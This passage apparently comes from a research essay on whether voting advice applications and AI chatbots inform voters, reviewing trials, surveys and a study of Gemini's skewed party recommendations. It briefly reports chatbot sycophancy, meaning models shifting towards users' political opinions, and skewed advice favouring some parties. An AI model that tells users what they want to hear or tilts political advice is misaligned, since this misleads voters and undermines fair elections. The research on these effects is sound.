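A general-purpose chatbot has to make the same choices when someone asks it which party to vote for, but it makes them again in each conversation and doesn't publish them. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini the voters' positions and priorities as numbers, so it didn't have to choose the issues or interpret anyone's words. Gemini still recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample. The figure was 19% under a salience-weighted city-block rule, which adds up the distances between voter and party on each issue, giving more weight to the voter's priorities. That rule took the parties' positions from an expert survey.

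The two researchers can only suggest reasons. Gemini may have placed the parties differently from the experts, for instance by treating the Christian democrats as more moderate on immigration, which would push voters who want less immigration towards the AfD. It may have replaced the voters' priorities with its own weighting of the issues, or used something like the directional model instead of the distances used in the benchmark. The AfD may also appear more often in the text Google used to train the model. With a VAA, a researcher could confirm or rule out most of these explanations by looking up the party positions, the weights and the formula.

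In a real conversation, the chatbot has more to decide. It has to choose which parties to mention, which was the subject of both German court cases. If it names only two or three, a small party may have no way of finding out that it was left out. The chatbot must also turn ordinary sentences into positions and priorities. Suppose Marta complains at length about speed limits and the airport, then says briefly that the hospital must stay open. A chatbot might infer from the long complaints that those issues matter more to her. In the city-block calculation, counting them double is enough to change her match from B to A, although she never said that the hospital mattered less.

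When a chatbot lets a voter raise the issues herself, she may also leave one out. If Marta doesn't know that the hospital is under threat, she won't mention it, and A wins under all three rules. She would have learned that the hospital was an issue from a questionnaire that included it.

Developers could combine the two by using a chatbot for the conversation and a published formula for the arithmetic. Before calculating anything, the system would show Marta the positions and weights it had inferred from her words and ask her to correct them. She might then notice that it had given the airport twice the weight of the hospital. She would have more trouble noticing a mistake about where the parties stand, because that is what she came to the advisor to learn.

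## What trials of voting advice applications found

A voting advice application can make up for voter ignorance only if people learn from it or vote differently because of it. Researchers have studied whether users become more likely to vote, change their choice of party, or know more about where the parties stand. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* combined 55 estimates from 22 studies, with 73,673 participants in nine countries.

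On average, VAA users' odds of voting were 1.87 times those of non-users, and their odds of changing their vote were 1.44 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 70% of non-users vote, a ratio of 1.87 implies that about 81% of users do. It would be very surprising if a few minutes on a website had such a large effect. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz cite research in which door-to-door canvassing raised turnout by only 0.8 percentage points in Europe and 2.5 in the United States.

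The result for knowledge was weaker. The partial correlation between using a VAA and knowing the parties' positions was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.01 to 0.18.

### People who would have voted anyway

Most of the 22 studies compared people who had chosen to use a VAA with people who hadn't. Such a comparison can show a large effect even if the tool does nothing. Suppose a town has 1,000 citizens, half of them interested in politics, and using a VAA doesn't change whether anyone votes. Of the interested half, 90% vote and 40% use a VAA. Of the other half, 50% vote and 10% use one. Then 205 of the 250 users vote (82%), compared with 495 of the 750 non-users (66%). The odds ratio is about 2.3, larger than the one in the meta-analysis.

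Experiments avoid this self-selection by randomly choosing who gets the tool or an invitation to use it. When Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz looked only at experiments, the odds ratio for turnout fell from 1.87 to 1.24, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.72. An odds ratio of 1.24 would raise turnout from 70% to 74%, but anything from 68% to 80% would fit the data. The odds ratio for changing one's vote fell from 1.44 to 1.04. If 20% of people would have switched parties anyway, 26% of VAA users would switch at the higher ratio and 21% at the lower one. Self-selection therefore probably explains much of the apparent effect, but these experiments were too few and too small to rule out a remaining effect.

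### Two studies of smartvote

Researchers can also try to correct for self-selection without an experiment. Germann and Gemenis (2019), in *Getting out the Vote with Voting Advice Applications*, did this for smartvote, the Swiss VAA, using a survey of 4,392 people after the 2007 federal election. They gave some non-users more weight than others, so that the group as a whole matched the users in age, education, political activity, past turnout and other characteristics. Users were still 7.7 percentage points more likely to have voted. Germann and Gemenis estimated that smartvote raised national turnout by about 1.2 points, at a cost of nine Swiss francs per extra vote.

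They then applied the same method to earlier cantonal elections, when no VAA was available. People who used smartvote in 2007 were 8 points more likely to have voted in those elections too, which smartvote could not have caused. After the weighting, this gap disappeared, as it should if the method works. But the confidence interval was wide, from −11.7 to 6.0 points, so the method could still have had a bias almost as large as the effect it found.

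In *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?*, Benesch, Heim and colleagues compared changes in turnout between cantons that had just got smartvote and cantons that hadn't, instead of matching users with non-users. They could do this because smartvote became available for cantonal elections at different times. If turnout fell from 45% to 44% in a canton that got smartvote and from 42% to 40% in one that didn't, for example, they would estimate that smartvote had raised turnout by one point, assuming it would otherwise have fallen equally in both. Using official results from 23 cantons between 1995 and 2018, they estimated the actual effect at 0.06 points, which is practically zero.

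The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The cantonal estimate has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so a true effect of 1.2 points is barely possible. But the cantonal study is better evidence, because it doesn't rely on a survey to measure everything that might make someone both vote and use smartvote. It also shows that simply comparing users with non-users can be misleading. In surveys after federal elections, smartvote users' turnout was 16.9 points higher than non-users'. If smartvote had caused the whole gap and 17% of voters used it, overall turnout would have risen by nearly three points, which the cantonal results rule out.

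Smartvote seems to have changed how people filled in their ballots. Swiss voters can cross out names on a party's list and write in candidates from other parties, and smartvote ranks individual candidates regardless of party. After smartvote was introduced, the share of ballots that voters had modified rose by about 2 percentage points, and the share of votes for candidates written in from other lists rose by about 2.5 points. The statistical evidence for both changes is fairly weak, but one would expect them from a tool that ranks individual candidates. No party's overall share of the vote changed significantly.

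### Turnout in experiments

With experiments, the problem is that people don't always do what the researchers ask. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* (Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues) cites a Swiss trial in which 83% of the people invited to use a VAA did so, but so did 69% of those not invited. If using a VAA raised a person's chance of voting by 5 percentage points, that 14-point difference in use would produce a difference in turnout of only 0.7 points. The trial had 1,789 participants, according to *Quality Not Quantity* (Frese, Hix and Lachat, 2025), and chance alone could easily produce a two-point gap in a sample of that size.

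Before the 2024 European Parliament election, Frese and colleagues ran a much larger trial, with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France. They invited a random half to use EuroMPmatch, a VAA that compares users' opinions with how members of the parliament have voted. They found no significant effect on turnout, political knowledge, or how often people switched parties.

They regard this as a strong refutation of earlier studies that found large effects. That seems right, but the trial could easily have missed a gain of two or three points, because only about 40% of the people they invited used the tool. The trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two groups, which is about 4.6 points when turnout is around 70%. To produce that difference, EuroMPmatch would have had to raise its users' turnout by more than 11 points, which is about the size of the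 effect in the meta-analysis.

Germann and colleagues ran a trial with roughly 3,350 participants during the 2024 British general election campaign. Half had to complete a voting advice application called WhoGetsMyVote before they could finish the survey and be paid, and 99.7% of them did. The other half answered the same 25 policy questions but saw no advice. Germann and colleagues surveyed both groups three days later and again after the election, and found no effect on turnout.

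A study in Cyprus seems to contradict this. Ioannidis (2025), in *The power of alignment*, analysed 17,349 users of the VAA Choose4Cyprus before the 2021 parliamentary election. Among users asked before they saw any results, 63.3% intended to vote, compared with 74.1% of those asked after they saw a ranking of the parties. But Ioannidis measured only intentions, and the higher figure came from people who had just received advice they had sought. In the British trial, participants with little interest in politics also reported a stronger intention to vote immediately after using the VAA, but the effect soon vanished.

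The lack of a clear effect on turnout is disappointing for governments that fund VAAs to get more people to vote. It matters less for voter ignorance, since higher turnout doesn't make voters better informed.

### Do users follow the advice?

Many experiments measured how often people switched parties, which is a poor test of advice. Suppose 20 out of 100 people would switch during a campaign without any help. A VAA persuades five of the other 80 to move to a party that suits them better, and it reassures five of the 20 that their original choice was right, so they stay with it. Twenty people still switch, although the VAA has changed ten votes.

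To get round this, Frese and colleagues also compared parties that narrowly came first in a user's EuroMPmatch ranking with parties that narrowly missed first place. If a voter agrees 71% with one party and 70% with another, her opinions give her hardly any more reason to choose the first. Yet coming first raised a party's chance of getting the user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points.

Frese and colleagues conclude that VAAs improve the quality of vote switching. Hix helped to develop EuroMPmatch, but the three researchers registered their main analyses in advance, so the finding itself is fairly credible. It does lose statistical significance when they look only at the very closest contests. Their interpretation is more doubtful, because the finding is better evidence that rankings influence voters than that voters benefit from them. Switching from a 70% match to a 71% match barely improves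 a vote, and a different matching rule might have put the other party first. The effect was especially strong when the top two parties had clearly different ideologies, so a trivial difference in scores could lead someone to vote for a quite different party.

Better evidence of a benefit would be that people move towards parties they agree with and away from those they don't. Germann, Mendez and Gemenis (2023), in *Do voting advice applications affect party preferences?*, ran six experiments in Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Spain and the UK and found this in all of them. Some users rated how likely they were to vote for each party before seeing the advice and others afterwards, a method that Garry, Matthews and colleagues had used in Northern Ireland in *The Impact of Voter Advice Applications (VAAs) in Divided Places*. Learning that a party was a good match raised its rating by 0.25 to 0.5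 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and a bad match generally lowered it by a similar amount. Because everyone saw the advice in the end, these experiments could measure only its immediate effect.

The 2024 British trial followed people for longer. The table shows how WhoGetsMyVote changed participants' attitudes to the party that agreed with them most.

| Effect on the top-ranked party | Immediately | Three days later | After the election |
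|---|---|---|---|
| How close participants thought it was to them on policy (0–10) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| How likely they were ever to vote for it (0–10) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Share intending to vote for it, or who had done so | +3.7 points | +3.0 points | +1.6 points |

The last figure could easily be due to chance. The VAA had practically no effect on the votes of people who already had a party in mind before they used it, but among undecided people the effect was 6.7 percentage points, which was statistically significant. Some participants may have been unwilling to waste a vote on a party with no chance in their constituency. When Germann and colleagues counted the party that tactical voters said they really preferred, the overall effect rose from 1.6 to 3 points, so VAAs may have more influence under proportional representation.

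These effects would still change only a small share of votes. Suppose a million people vote and a fifth of them use a VAA. If 22% of those users are undecided, as in Germann, Mendez and Gemenis's experiment during the 2019 British general election, an effect of 6.7 points among them moves about 2,900 votes to the parties at the top of users' lists. That is 0.3% of all votes, spread across several parties. The true figure may be lower, because participants in the 2024 trial were paid and were probably more attentive than ordinary users. Among about 29,000 people who used the public version of WhoGetsMyVote, the immediate effect on party ratings was half as large.

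In Cyprus, Ioannidis found no sign that advice brought people's first choices closer to their own opinions, but it did make them more open to other parties. When asked which party they would choose with a second vote, 54.7% of users who had seen the ranking named one, compared with 42.3% of those who hadn't seen any results. This would fit the British results if most of the Cypriot users had already settled on a party.

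A VAA's influence on voters can be temporary. In *Closing the information gap in competitive authoritarian regimes?*, Andi, Çarkoğlu and Banducci tested a VAA in Istanbul around the 2019 local elections. They gave a random half of participants access to the tool, which covered 20 issues and placed users on a political map. According to the University of Exeter's *Influence of voting advice web tools is limited during elections*, centrists who used it became less likely to say they would vote for the government alliance, and support for the opposition candidate fell among far-right voters. Both effects disappeared within two months.

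Advice whose effect fades in two months can still decide a close election if people get it the week before. But in Britain, the effect on how close people felt to their top-ranked party fell by two-thirds in less than two weeks, so a VAA used at the start of a long campaign may have little influence by polling day. Voters would also need the advice again at the next election.

### What users learn

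Germann and colleagues describe the change in how close British participants felt to the parties as a gain in knowledge. Knowing which party agrees with you is useful, and VAAs mainly try to tell people this, but the trial measured this knowledge against the VAA's own ranking. Participants who believed that ranking would count as better informed even if a different selection of statements would have reversed it.

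She might also know nothing about the party's policies. Germann and colleagues point out that many VAA users never open the pages that explain where the parties stand. Like Brennan's Sally, she would be relying on someone else's judgement, which doesn't help her judge what her party does in office.

Few studies have tested whether VAAs teach people the parties' positions, and their results are mixed. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz found only four that they could include. The only experiment, from Germany in 2017, found a modest gain, with a partial correlation of 0.13. The largest study, from the Netherlands in 2014, found that users knew slightly less than comparable non-users. Frese and colleagues tested their participants several weeks after the invitation, using questions that EuroMPmatch could have helped them answer, and found no gain. But their quizzes didn't ask people to match parties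 to policies, so they may have missed what users were most likely to remember.

None of these studies tested whether users learned what the policies would do. VAAs are hardly designed to teach that, but AI advisors could teach it, so trials of AI advisors have to test whether users learn it.

### Who uses VAAs and who responds to them

VAA users still tend to be young, educated and interested in politics, and Garzia and Ferreira da Silva found no reliable sign that the educational gap has narrowed. In Switzerland, 26% of voters with a university degree used smartvote in 2015, compared with 14% of those without one. Benesch and colleagues found that this gap had hardly changed since 2007. Users also lean left. According to Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, someone on the far left is about four points more likely to use a VAA than someone on the far right.

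Although graduates use VAAs more, the tools also reach less educated voters. If 30% of Swiss voters had degrees, most smartvote users would not have one, but 86% of voters without a degree would still not use it. At these rates of use, smartvote would also tend to widen the knowledge gap between the two groups, because each user without a degree would have to learn nearly twice as much from it as each graduate user to keep the gap from growing.

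Some evidence suggests that less engaged people respond more to the advice. In experiments by Germann, Mendez and Gemenis, users with little interest in politics changed their ratings more than others did in Greece and in the 2019 British general election, though not clearly elsewhere. Education made no consistent difference, and in Bulgaria graduates changed their ratings more. In the 2024 British trial, less educated participants changed their opinions of the parties more than others did, but there was no sign that the advice affected their votes more. Mendez and Triga reanalysed experiments in five countries and found that the characteristics of the advice also affect how strongly voters respond to it.

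The 2024 trial also found that participants who identified with a party were just as likely to revise their opinions of the parties as those who didn't. This gives some reason for optimism about partisans, since loyalty to a party didn't stop them from accepting unwelcome information about how well it matched their views. It doesn't show that they would accept evidence against their party's policies, because a VAA takes their policy opinions as given.

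Experiments inside a public VAA can't show how people who never use one would respond. The 2024 trial is more informative about them because Germann and colleagues paid people who might never have looked for a VAA to complete one. Schools could do something similar without payment, since pupils already have to attend. How a teacher introduces the tool may then matter a great deal. In *Low Education, Low Impact?*, Wurthmann, Hagemann and Marschall (2026) studied users with less education and concluded that the learning environment was crucial to their experience of the tool.

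## Whether AI advisors inform the voters who know least

Voting advice applications (VAAs) mostly attract people who are already interested in politics. Atkinson and Saproza, like Erikson, expect chatbots to reach a larger and more varied audience because so many people already use them for other things. But people who use a chatbot for other things may never ask it about an election.

### Who asks chatbots about elections

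Surveys have mostly measured whether people use chatbots to look up political information, not whether they ask them how to vote. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. They estimate that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their choice. But when they asked where people had got political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% mentioned chatbots, while 54% mentioned television.

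American figures are similar. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) describes a mid-October 2026 survey of 5,273 people, in which 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the coming elections. These users often wanted to know candidates' positions or check a claim. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled that May said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The gap may mean that some people didn't follow through, but the two polls also covered different populations.

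Asking for voting advice seems to be rarer. Erikson put the share at nearly 5% of British voters in May 2026. In the Netherlands, de León, Votta and colleagues surveyed 1,220 people before the parliamentary election of October 2025. One in ten said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, which could include people who only wanted an issue explained. More people accept the idea than act on it. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 37% of the 1,000 American adults surveyed said they would be comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

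| | All | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch citizens likely to ask AI for election advice | 10% | 17% (18–34) | 6% (55 and over) |
| American voters likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% | 21% (under 35) | 8% (over 65) |
| American adults comfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate | 37% | 48% (30–49) | 22% (65 and over) |

Chatbots therefore appeal most to younger people, as VAAs do. Education matters more for the epistocrat's worry, but these three surveys report results by age, not education. The nearest substitute is Caucus AI's figure for voters undecided about which party to support for Congress. Only 9% of them expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic and 17% of Republican voters. Undecided voters also expected to use every other source in the poll less, including news articles and friends, so they may not be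 looking for information at all. The poll also gives some reason for optimism, since 21% of voters of colour expected to use a chatbot, compared with 12% of white voters.

The users journalists have interviewed were hardly ignorant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for well-regarded progressive groups and strategic voting options. She wanted to keep a Republican from advancing in a mayoral primary, and Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another candidate she was considering. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He asked for a list of the races, then explained that he usually votes for Republicans unless they belong to Donald Trump's movement. Both voters knew what they wanted and could ask precise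 questions.

AI might also reach people who never ask it about elections. In the Caucus AI poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often shows an AI-written summary above its results. People also ask chatbots about taxes, courts and public services. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that in real conversations, seeking information, writing and processing documents account for 89.5% of users' political messages. Someone who wants help with a benefits form has a stake in the next election even if she doesn't follow politics. A chatbot could mention that the parties disagree about the benefit, but its maker would then decide when to bring up politics with people who hadn't asked.

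### BallotBot

Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025), in *BallotBot*, tested whether an AI advisor teaches voters anything, using a chatbot that took its answers from California's official 144-page voter guide. Before the November 2024 election, they quizzed 1,463 Californians, each on one of three ballot propositions, which covered the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug crimes. During the quiz, a randomly chosen half could consult BallotBot, and the others could consult the guide.

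The two groups did equally well on basic questions, whose answers were on the first page or two of the guide's section on the proposition. On questions that required further reading, BallotBot users got 89% right and guide users 76%, so the chatbot cut the number of wrong answers by more than half. BallotBot users answered these questions about seven seconds faster but were slower on the basic ones.

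Ash and colleagues also found less overconfidence among BallotBot users, who were 55% less likely to give a wrong answer to the harder questions and feel sure of it. That would be valuable, because a voter who feels sure of a mistake has no reason to check it. But wrong answers of all kinds fell by 56%, so users may have been no better at judging their own knowledge and may simply have made fewer mistakes.

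The quiz resembled an open-book exam, and just over a third of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that participants had pasted in, so the scores partly measure how well the chatbot finds answers. When Ash and colleagues gave another quiz a week later, without either source, both groups got about 66% right. The roughly 14% of BallotBot users who had gone back to it during the week scored nine points higher than the others. These returning users were older and more often Democrats, and may also have been more motivated. Forgetting matters less if a voter can consult the chatbot while filling in a postal ballot, but it does matter if she is supposed to follow what the government does afterwards.

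To find out whether BallotBot made learning seem easier, Ash and colleagues asked participants how much they would want to be paid to answer one more question. Among those who had just seen their quiz scores, people who knew little about the proposition beforehand asked for about 6 cents less if they had BallotBot. The average with the guide was 47 cents. People without a college education asked for 12 cents less, but this comparison included only 123 of them. Participants who hadn't seen their scores showed no such difference.

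This is direct evidence that a chatbot can reduce the effort that makes ignorance rational, at least for people who can see that it works. It doesn't show that they learned more than others. The sample was also far from typical of uninformed voters, since 80% had been to college.

BallotBot had no clear effect on whether people voted. Support for both the rent-control and the crime proposition was about nine points higher among its users, but each comparison involved fewer than 250 people, so chance could easily explain the gaps. With so few people, the trial couldn't have detected a modest effect on votes in either direction.

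### Chatbots compared with search engines

BallotBot was tested against a long official document, but most people who want to know something about politics would use a search engine. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore compared chatbots with internet search. They asked 1,147 British residents how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants then researched two of these topics and rated the statements again. Some had to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral), and the rest used a search engine.

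Researching a topic made people more inclined to believe true statements and less inclined to believe false ones, whether they used chatbots or search. The estimated benefit was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and the difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. The 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, two minutes sooner than the others.

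In another trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction noticeably changed what people learned. This is reassuring about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, but participants had only one short session on topics the researchers picked. Voters who choose their own questions might get less correction. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, found that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial opinion in 60% to 90% of conversations. The users were AI systems playing people with different politics, so the audit doesn't show what real users would have come to believe.

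These trials used models from 2024. Current chatbots are much more capable and can usually search the web, so their answers are probably better. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* adds that AI models are becoming more persuasive.

To reduce voter ignorance, a chatbot has to do more than teach as well as a search engine, because search engines have been free for decades and many voters still know little. Everyone in the trial had to do some research, but a voter who would never have searched benefits only if a chatbot makes her more willing to start. At the end of the survey, 12% of BallotBot users opened information about another proposition, compared with 7% of guide users, which is a small sign that a chatbot can have this effect.

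### Feeling informed

A conversation might help less educated voters in ways that a quiz doesn't. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-4o chatbot with 331 Germans in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. The chatbot first answered users' questions about the election, then took them through ten policy statements, much as Wahl-O-Mat does. Users could ask what a statement meant before responding to it. The chatbot explained how their answers compared with the positions of the parties they had chosen, and ranked those parties at the end. Only 39% of users responded to all ten statements.

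Ten users gave longer interviews. One found Wahl-O-Mat's results page "a wall of text", and another had only ever looked at its percentages. A third said the chatbot made her think about why she was for or against something, because she couldn't just click a button. When Zhu and colleagues asked all the participants whether they understood the political landscape better, the median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The odds of a higher rating were about twice as high for people without a degree as for people with at least a master's.

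This looks like the pattern optimists hope for, but the study had no control group and did not test knowledge. It also reached few people who don't already use VAAs. About 88% of participants had used Wahl-O-Mat before, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible German voters. Participants with the least interest in politics were, if anything, less likely to report a large gain than those with the most, though that difference could be due to chance.

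People can also feel better informed than they are. In an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India, *The News with ChatGPT* found that those who got their news through GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at telling misinformation from the truth. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that supports a voter's existing leaning, making her more confident without teaching her much.

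What people gain from talking to a chatbot may also depend on their own engagement and attitudes. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) studied which features of political conversations with chatbots correlate with gains in knowledge and confidence. Users' engagement and political efficacy, meaning their belief that they can understand and influence politics, mattered more than the chatbot's explanations. This suggests that clearer explanations alone may do little for a voter who thinks she can't understand politics.

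### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

An advisor could improve someone's vote without teaching her anything, as Sally's sister did by telling her whom to support. Atkinson and Saproza's November 2026 study is about this possibility. They gave Gemini opinions and priorities from a survey taken after the 2025 German federal election. Respondents placed themselves between lower taxes and more social services, between easier and stricter immigration, and between climate protection and economic growth.

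Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini the answers in batches of 20 people, withholding personal characteristics such as age, education and class, and Gemini named one party for each person. They then calculated voter-party congruence, using the importance-weighted distance that matched Ruth with the pro-tariff candidate. They compared Gemini's choice with the person's real vote and with the choice of what they call the "expert model", a rule that uses an expert survey to find the party with the highest congruence.

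Just over half of the voters would have had a closer match if they had followed Gemini's advice, and just over 12% would have had a worse one. For just over a third, Gemini recommended the party they had voted for. The average gain was 7.84 points of congruence, roughly what a voter would gain by switching to a party 1.5 points closer to her, on the 11-point scale, on an issue she considers very important.

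The predicted gain was 43% higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. This is relevant to epistocracy because a voter exam would tend to exclude the least interested and least educated.

Gemini did less well than the expert model. It usually recommended a party on the correct side of politics, but for 32% of voters it chose one with lower congruence, and its mistakes favoured some parties over others. It recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, against 19% under the expert model. The difference is about 600 people in this sample, most of whom would have got the Christian Democrats or the FDP from the expert model. Just under 15% of the sample had voted for the AfD. On the left, Gemini recommended Die Linke to fewer than 2% of voters, compared with 5% under the expert model. Most of the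 voters who lost that recommendation got the Social Democrats instead.

When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the whole exercise, Gemini gave 85% of people the same party as before and each party's overall share hardly changed, so the skew towards the AfD was not random variation. The 15% who got a different answer would have had reason to doubt the advice, but asking again would not have removed the skew.

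Gemini's shortfall against the expert model did not depend on education or political interest, so less educated voters got advice of about the same quality as everyone else. They may still be more exposed to its errors, because someone who doesn't know how the Christian democrats differ from the AfD probably wouldn't question a recommendation that someone who follows politics might find surprising.

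### How much of the gain is built in

Atkinson and Saproza present their result as a proof of concept and acknowledge that voters choose for many reasons besides these three issues. Leaving out those other reasons makes the gains uncertain and also makes them look larger than they are.

Jonas, an imaginary voter, cares about pensions as well as the three issues in the survey, and gives all four an importance of 5. The table shows how far each of two parties is from his position.

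| Issue | Distance from Party A | Distance from Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 1 | 2 |
| Immigration | 1 | 2 |
| Climate | 1 | 2 |
| Pensions | 9 | 0 |
| Congruence on all four issues | −60 | −30 |
| Congruence without pensions | −15 | −30 |

Jonas votes for B, which is clearly right for him. An advisor that knows only about the first three issues tells him to vote for A. If he followed that advice, the study's measure would record a gain of 15 points, although he would lose 30 points by his own priorities.

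The expert model picks whichever party scores highest on this measure, so no real vote can score higher. Even a perfectly informed German voter who also considered a fourth issue, a candidate's honesty or a likely coalition could only have matched the model's score or fallen below it. Gemini agrees with the model about two-thirds of the time, so it shares much of this advantage.

The largest gains went to people who had voted for Die Linke or the BSW, a small party that combines left-wing economics with restrictive views on immigration. They gained 9 to 10 points more than Christian Democratic voters with similar characteristics. Gemini hardly ever recommended either party, so nearly all of these voters would have had to switch parties to follow its advice. Some may well have chosen badly, but others may have voted for the BSW because it opposed sending weapons to Ukraine, an issue that none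 of the three questions covered.

The larger gains among less educated and less interested voters have several possible explanations. These voters may have known less about the parties, as Atkinson and Saproza assume. They may have given more weight to things the survey left out, such as which candidate seemed trustworthy. Or their answers may have been less reliable. A person who picks numbers at random will usually seem to have voted for the wrong party, and Gemini will find one that fits the numbers much better, producing a large but meaningless gain. This is a serious possibility because Holleman and colleagues found that wording affects less politically sophisticated VAA users more.

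Researchers could use the existing data to check whether the gain comes mainly from scoring the advice on the same answers that produced it. They could give Gemini a voter's answers on taxes and climate only, and see whether the party it names is also closer to her on immigration than the party she voted for. Most of the gain should disappear on immigration if it comes mainly from the scoring, but some should remain if ignorance explains most of the mismatch.

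Atkinson and Saproza had to leave out people who didn't report voting, because there was no vote to compare with Gemini's choice, and that group probably includes many of the least informed. The study also couldn't test whether people would follow Gemini's advice, because nobody received it. In the British VAA trial by Germann and colleagues, people who already had a party in mind hardly changed their votes after seeing a ranking, so most of Gemini's potential gains might never occur.

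### A trial that would settle the question

In an experiment during the 2024 American campaign, 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either an AI voter guide or their preferred source of election information. The guide relied on Ballotpedia, a non-partisan encyclopaedia of American elections. According to Stanford Impact Labs' summary, *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, the guide's users chose candidates whose views were closer to their own and became more likely to say they would vote. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI can improve people's choices, but the summary doesn't include the size of the improvement or whether people with little political knowledge shared in it.

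More trials are coming. The Stanford team plans to test VoteMate, an assistant that answers questions about a voter's own ballot. Macdonald (2026) reports that Semra Sevi's team at the University of Toronto has built a chatbot that answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, which is meant to challenge voters' views as well as inform them.

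To show whether AI advisors can make up for voter ignorance, a trial would have to include people who rarely follow politics and test their knowledge before they receive any help. Researchers could then randomly assign each person an AI advisor, a VAA or nothing. A week later and again after the election, they would ask participants where the parties stand and what the main policies would probably do, without letting them look anything up.

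Measuring whether their votes had improved is harder, because agreement between voter and party on a few issues can mislead. Researchers could pay a random sample from each group to spend a day after the election studying the parties, with balanced materials and advocates from each side. If the advisor works, fewer of its users should then wish they had voted differently. This standard relies on the organisers to choose fair materials, but it lets voters decide what matters and doesn't reward an advisor for using the same formula as the researchers.

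The trial would also need to separate the effect of advice from people's willingness to seek it. Suppose an advisor raises the share of its users who make a choice they would keep from 50% to 55%. If everyone asked to use it does so, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If researchers only send invitations, and these raise use from 10% to 40%, the difference between the groups falls to 1.5 points and each group needs about 17,400 people. Paying people to use the advisor is the cheaper way to find out whether it works, but researchers need the invitations to learn how many people would use it without payment.

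*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows that a long trial is possible. Researchers paid registered voters in three American states to talk to a chatbot every week, and 81 percent completed the final survey. But the researchers had emailed 4.97 million people to enrol 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand, and those who joined were more politically engaged than registered voters in general. A trial for uninformed voters would probably have to recruit them in person, for instance through employers or job centres. If these voters learned a lot when paid but hardly ever accepted an unpaid invitation, making chatbots more accurate would do little to reduce voter ignorance. Governments would then do better to bring the advisors into schools and other places where people don't have to seek them out.

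## How accurately chatbots match voters to parties

A chatbot's advice can reduce ignorance only if it names a party that fits the voter. This is hard to judge from real conversations, because researchers seldom know which party would have suited the user best. They therefore invent voters whose best match they know, and check how often a chatbot names that party. Audits in the Netherlands, Hungary, Japan and Denmark have all found chatbots favouring certain parties, though apparently not always for the same reason.

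### How an audit works

An auditor can test a chatbot using the answers that a party gave to a voting advice application (VAA). She presents them as the views of an imaginary voter, who therefore agrees with the party on every question, and asks the chatbot something like "Who should I vote for?" Because chatbots don't always give the same answer, she repeats the question in new conversations. After doing this for every party, she counts how often the chatbot named the matching party and how often it named each party overall.

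She needs both counts. Suppose there are three parties with 100 profiles each, and she tests two chatbots.

| | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles that match the party | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chatbot 1, correct recommendations | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Chatbot 1, all recommendations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chatbot 2, correct recommendations | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Chatbot 2, all recommendations | 190 | 90 | 20 |

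Each chatbot is right for 210 of the 300 profiles, or 70%. Chatbot 1's mistakes leave the parties' totals unchanged. Chatbot 2 nearly doubles A's total, mostly by sending it people who agree with C. This is recommendation skew, where a system names some parties more or less often than it should according to the chosen benchmark. If many voters followed the advice, both chatbots would give a lot of them a poor match, but Chatbot 2 could also change who governs.

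A careful voter is more likely to notice a chatbot's mistakes if they are random than if they are skewed. If they are random, she may get a different party when she asks again and start to doubt the chatbot. A skewed chatbot may repeat the same wrong answer, which will reassure her.

Exact copies of a party's positions make the test easy. Real voters agree with different parties on different issues, and few have an opinion on 30 statements. A chatbot that can't match an exact copy to its party will probably do no better with real voters.

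### The missing centre in the Netherlands

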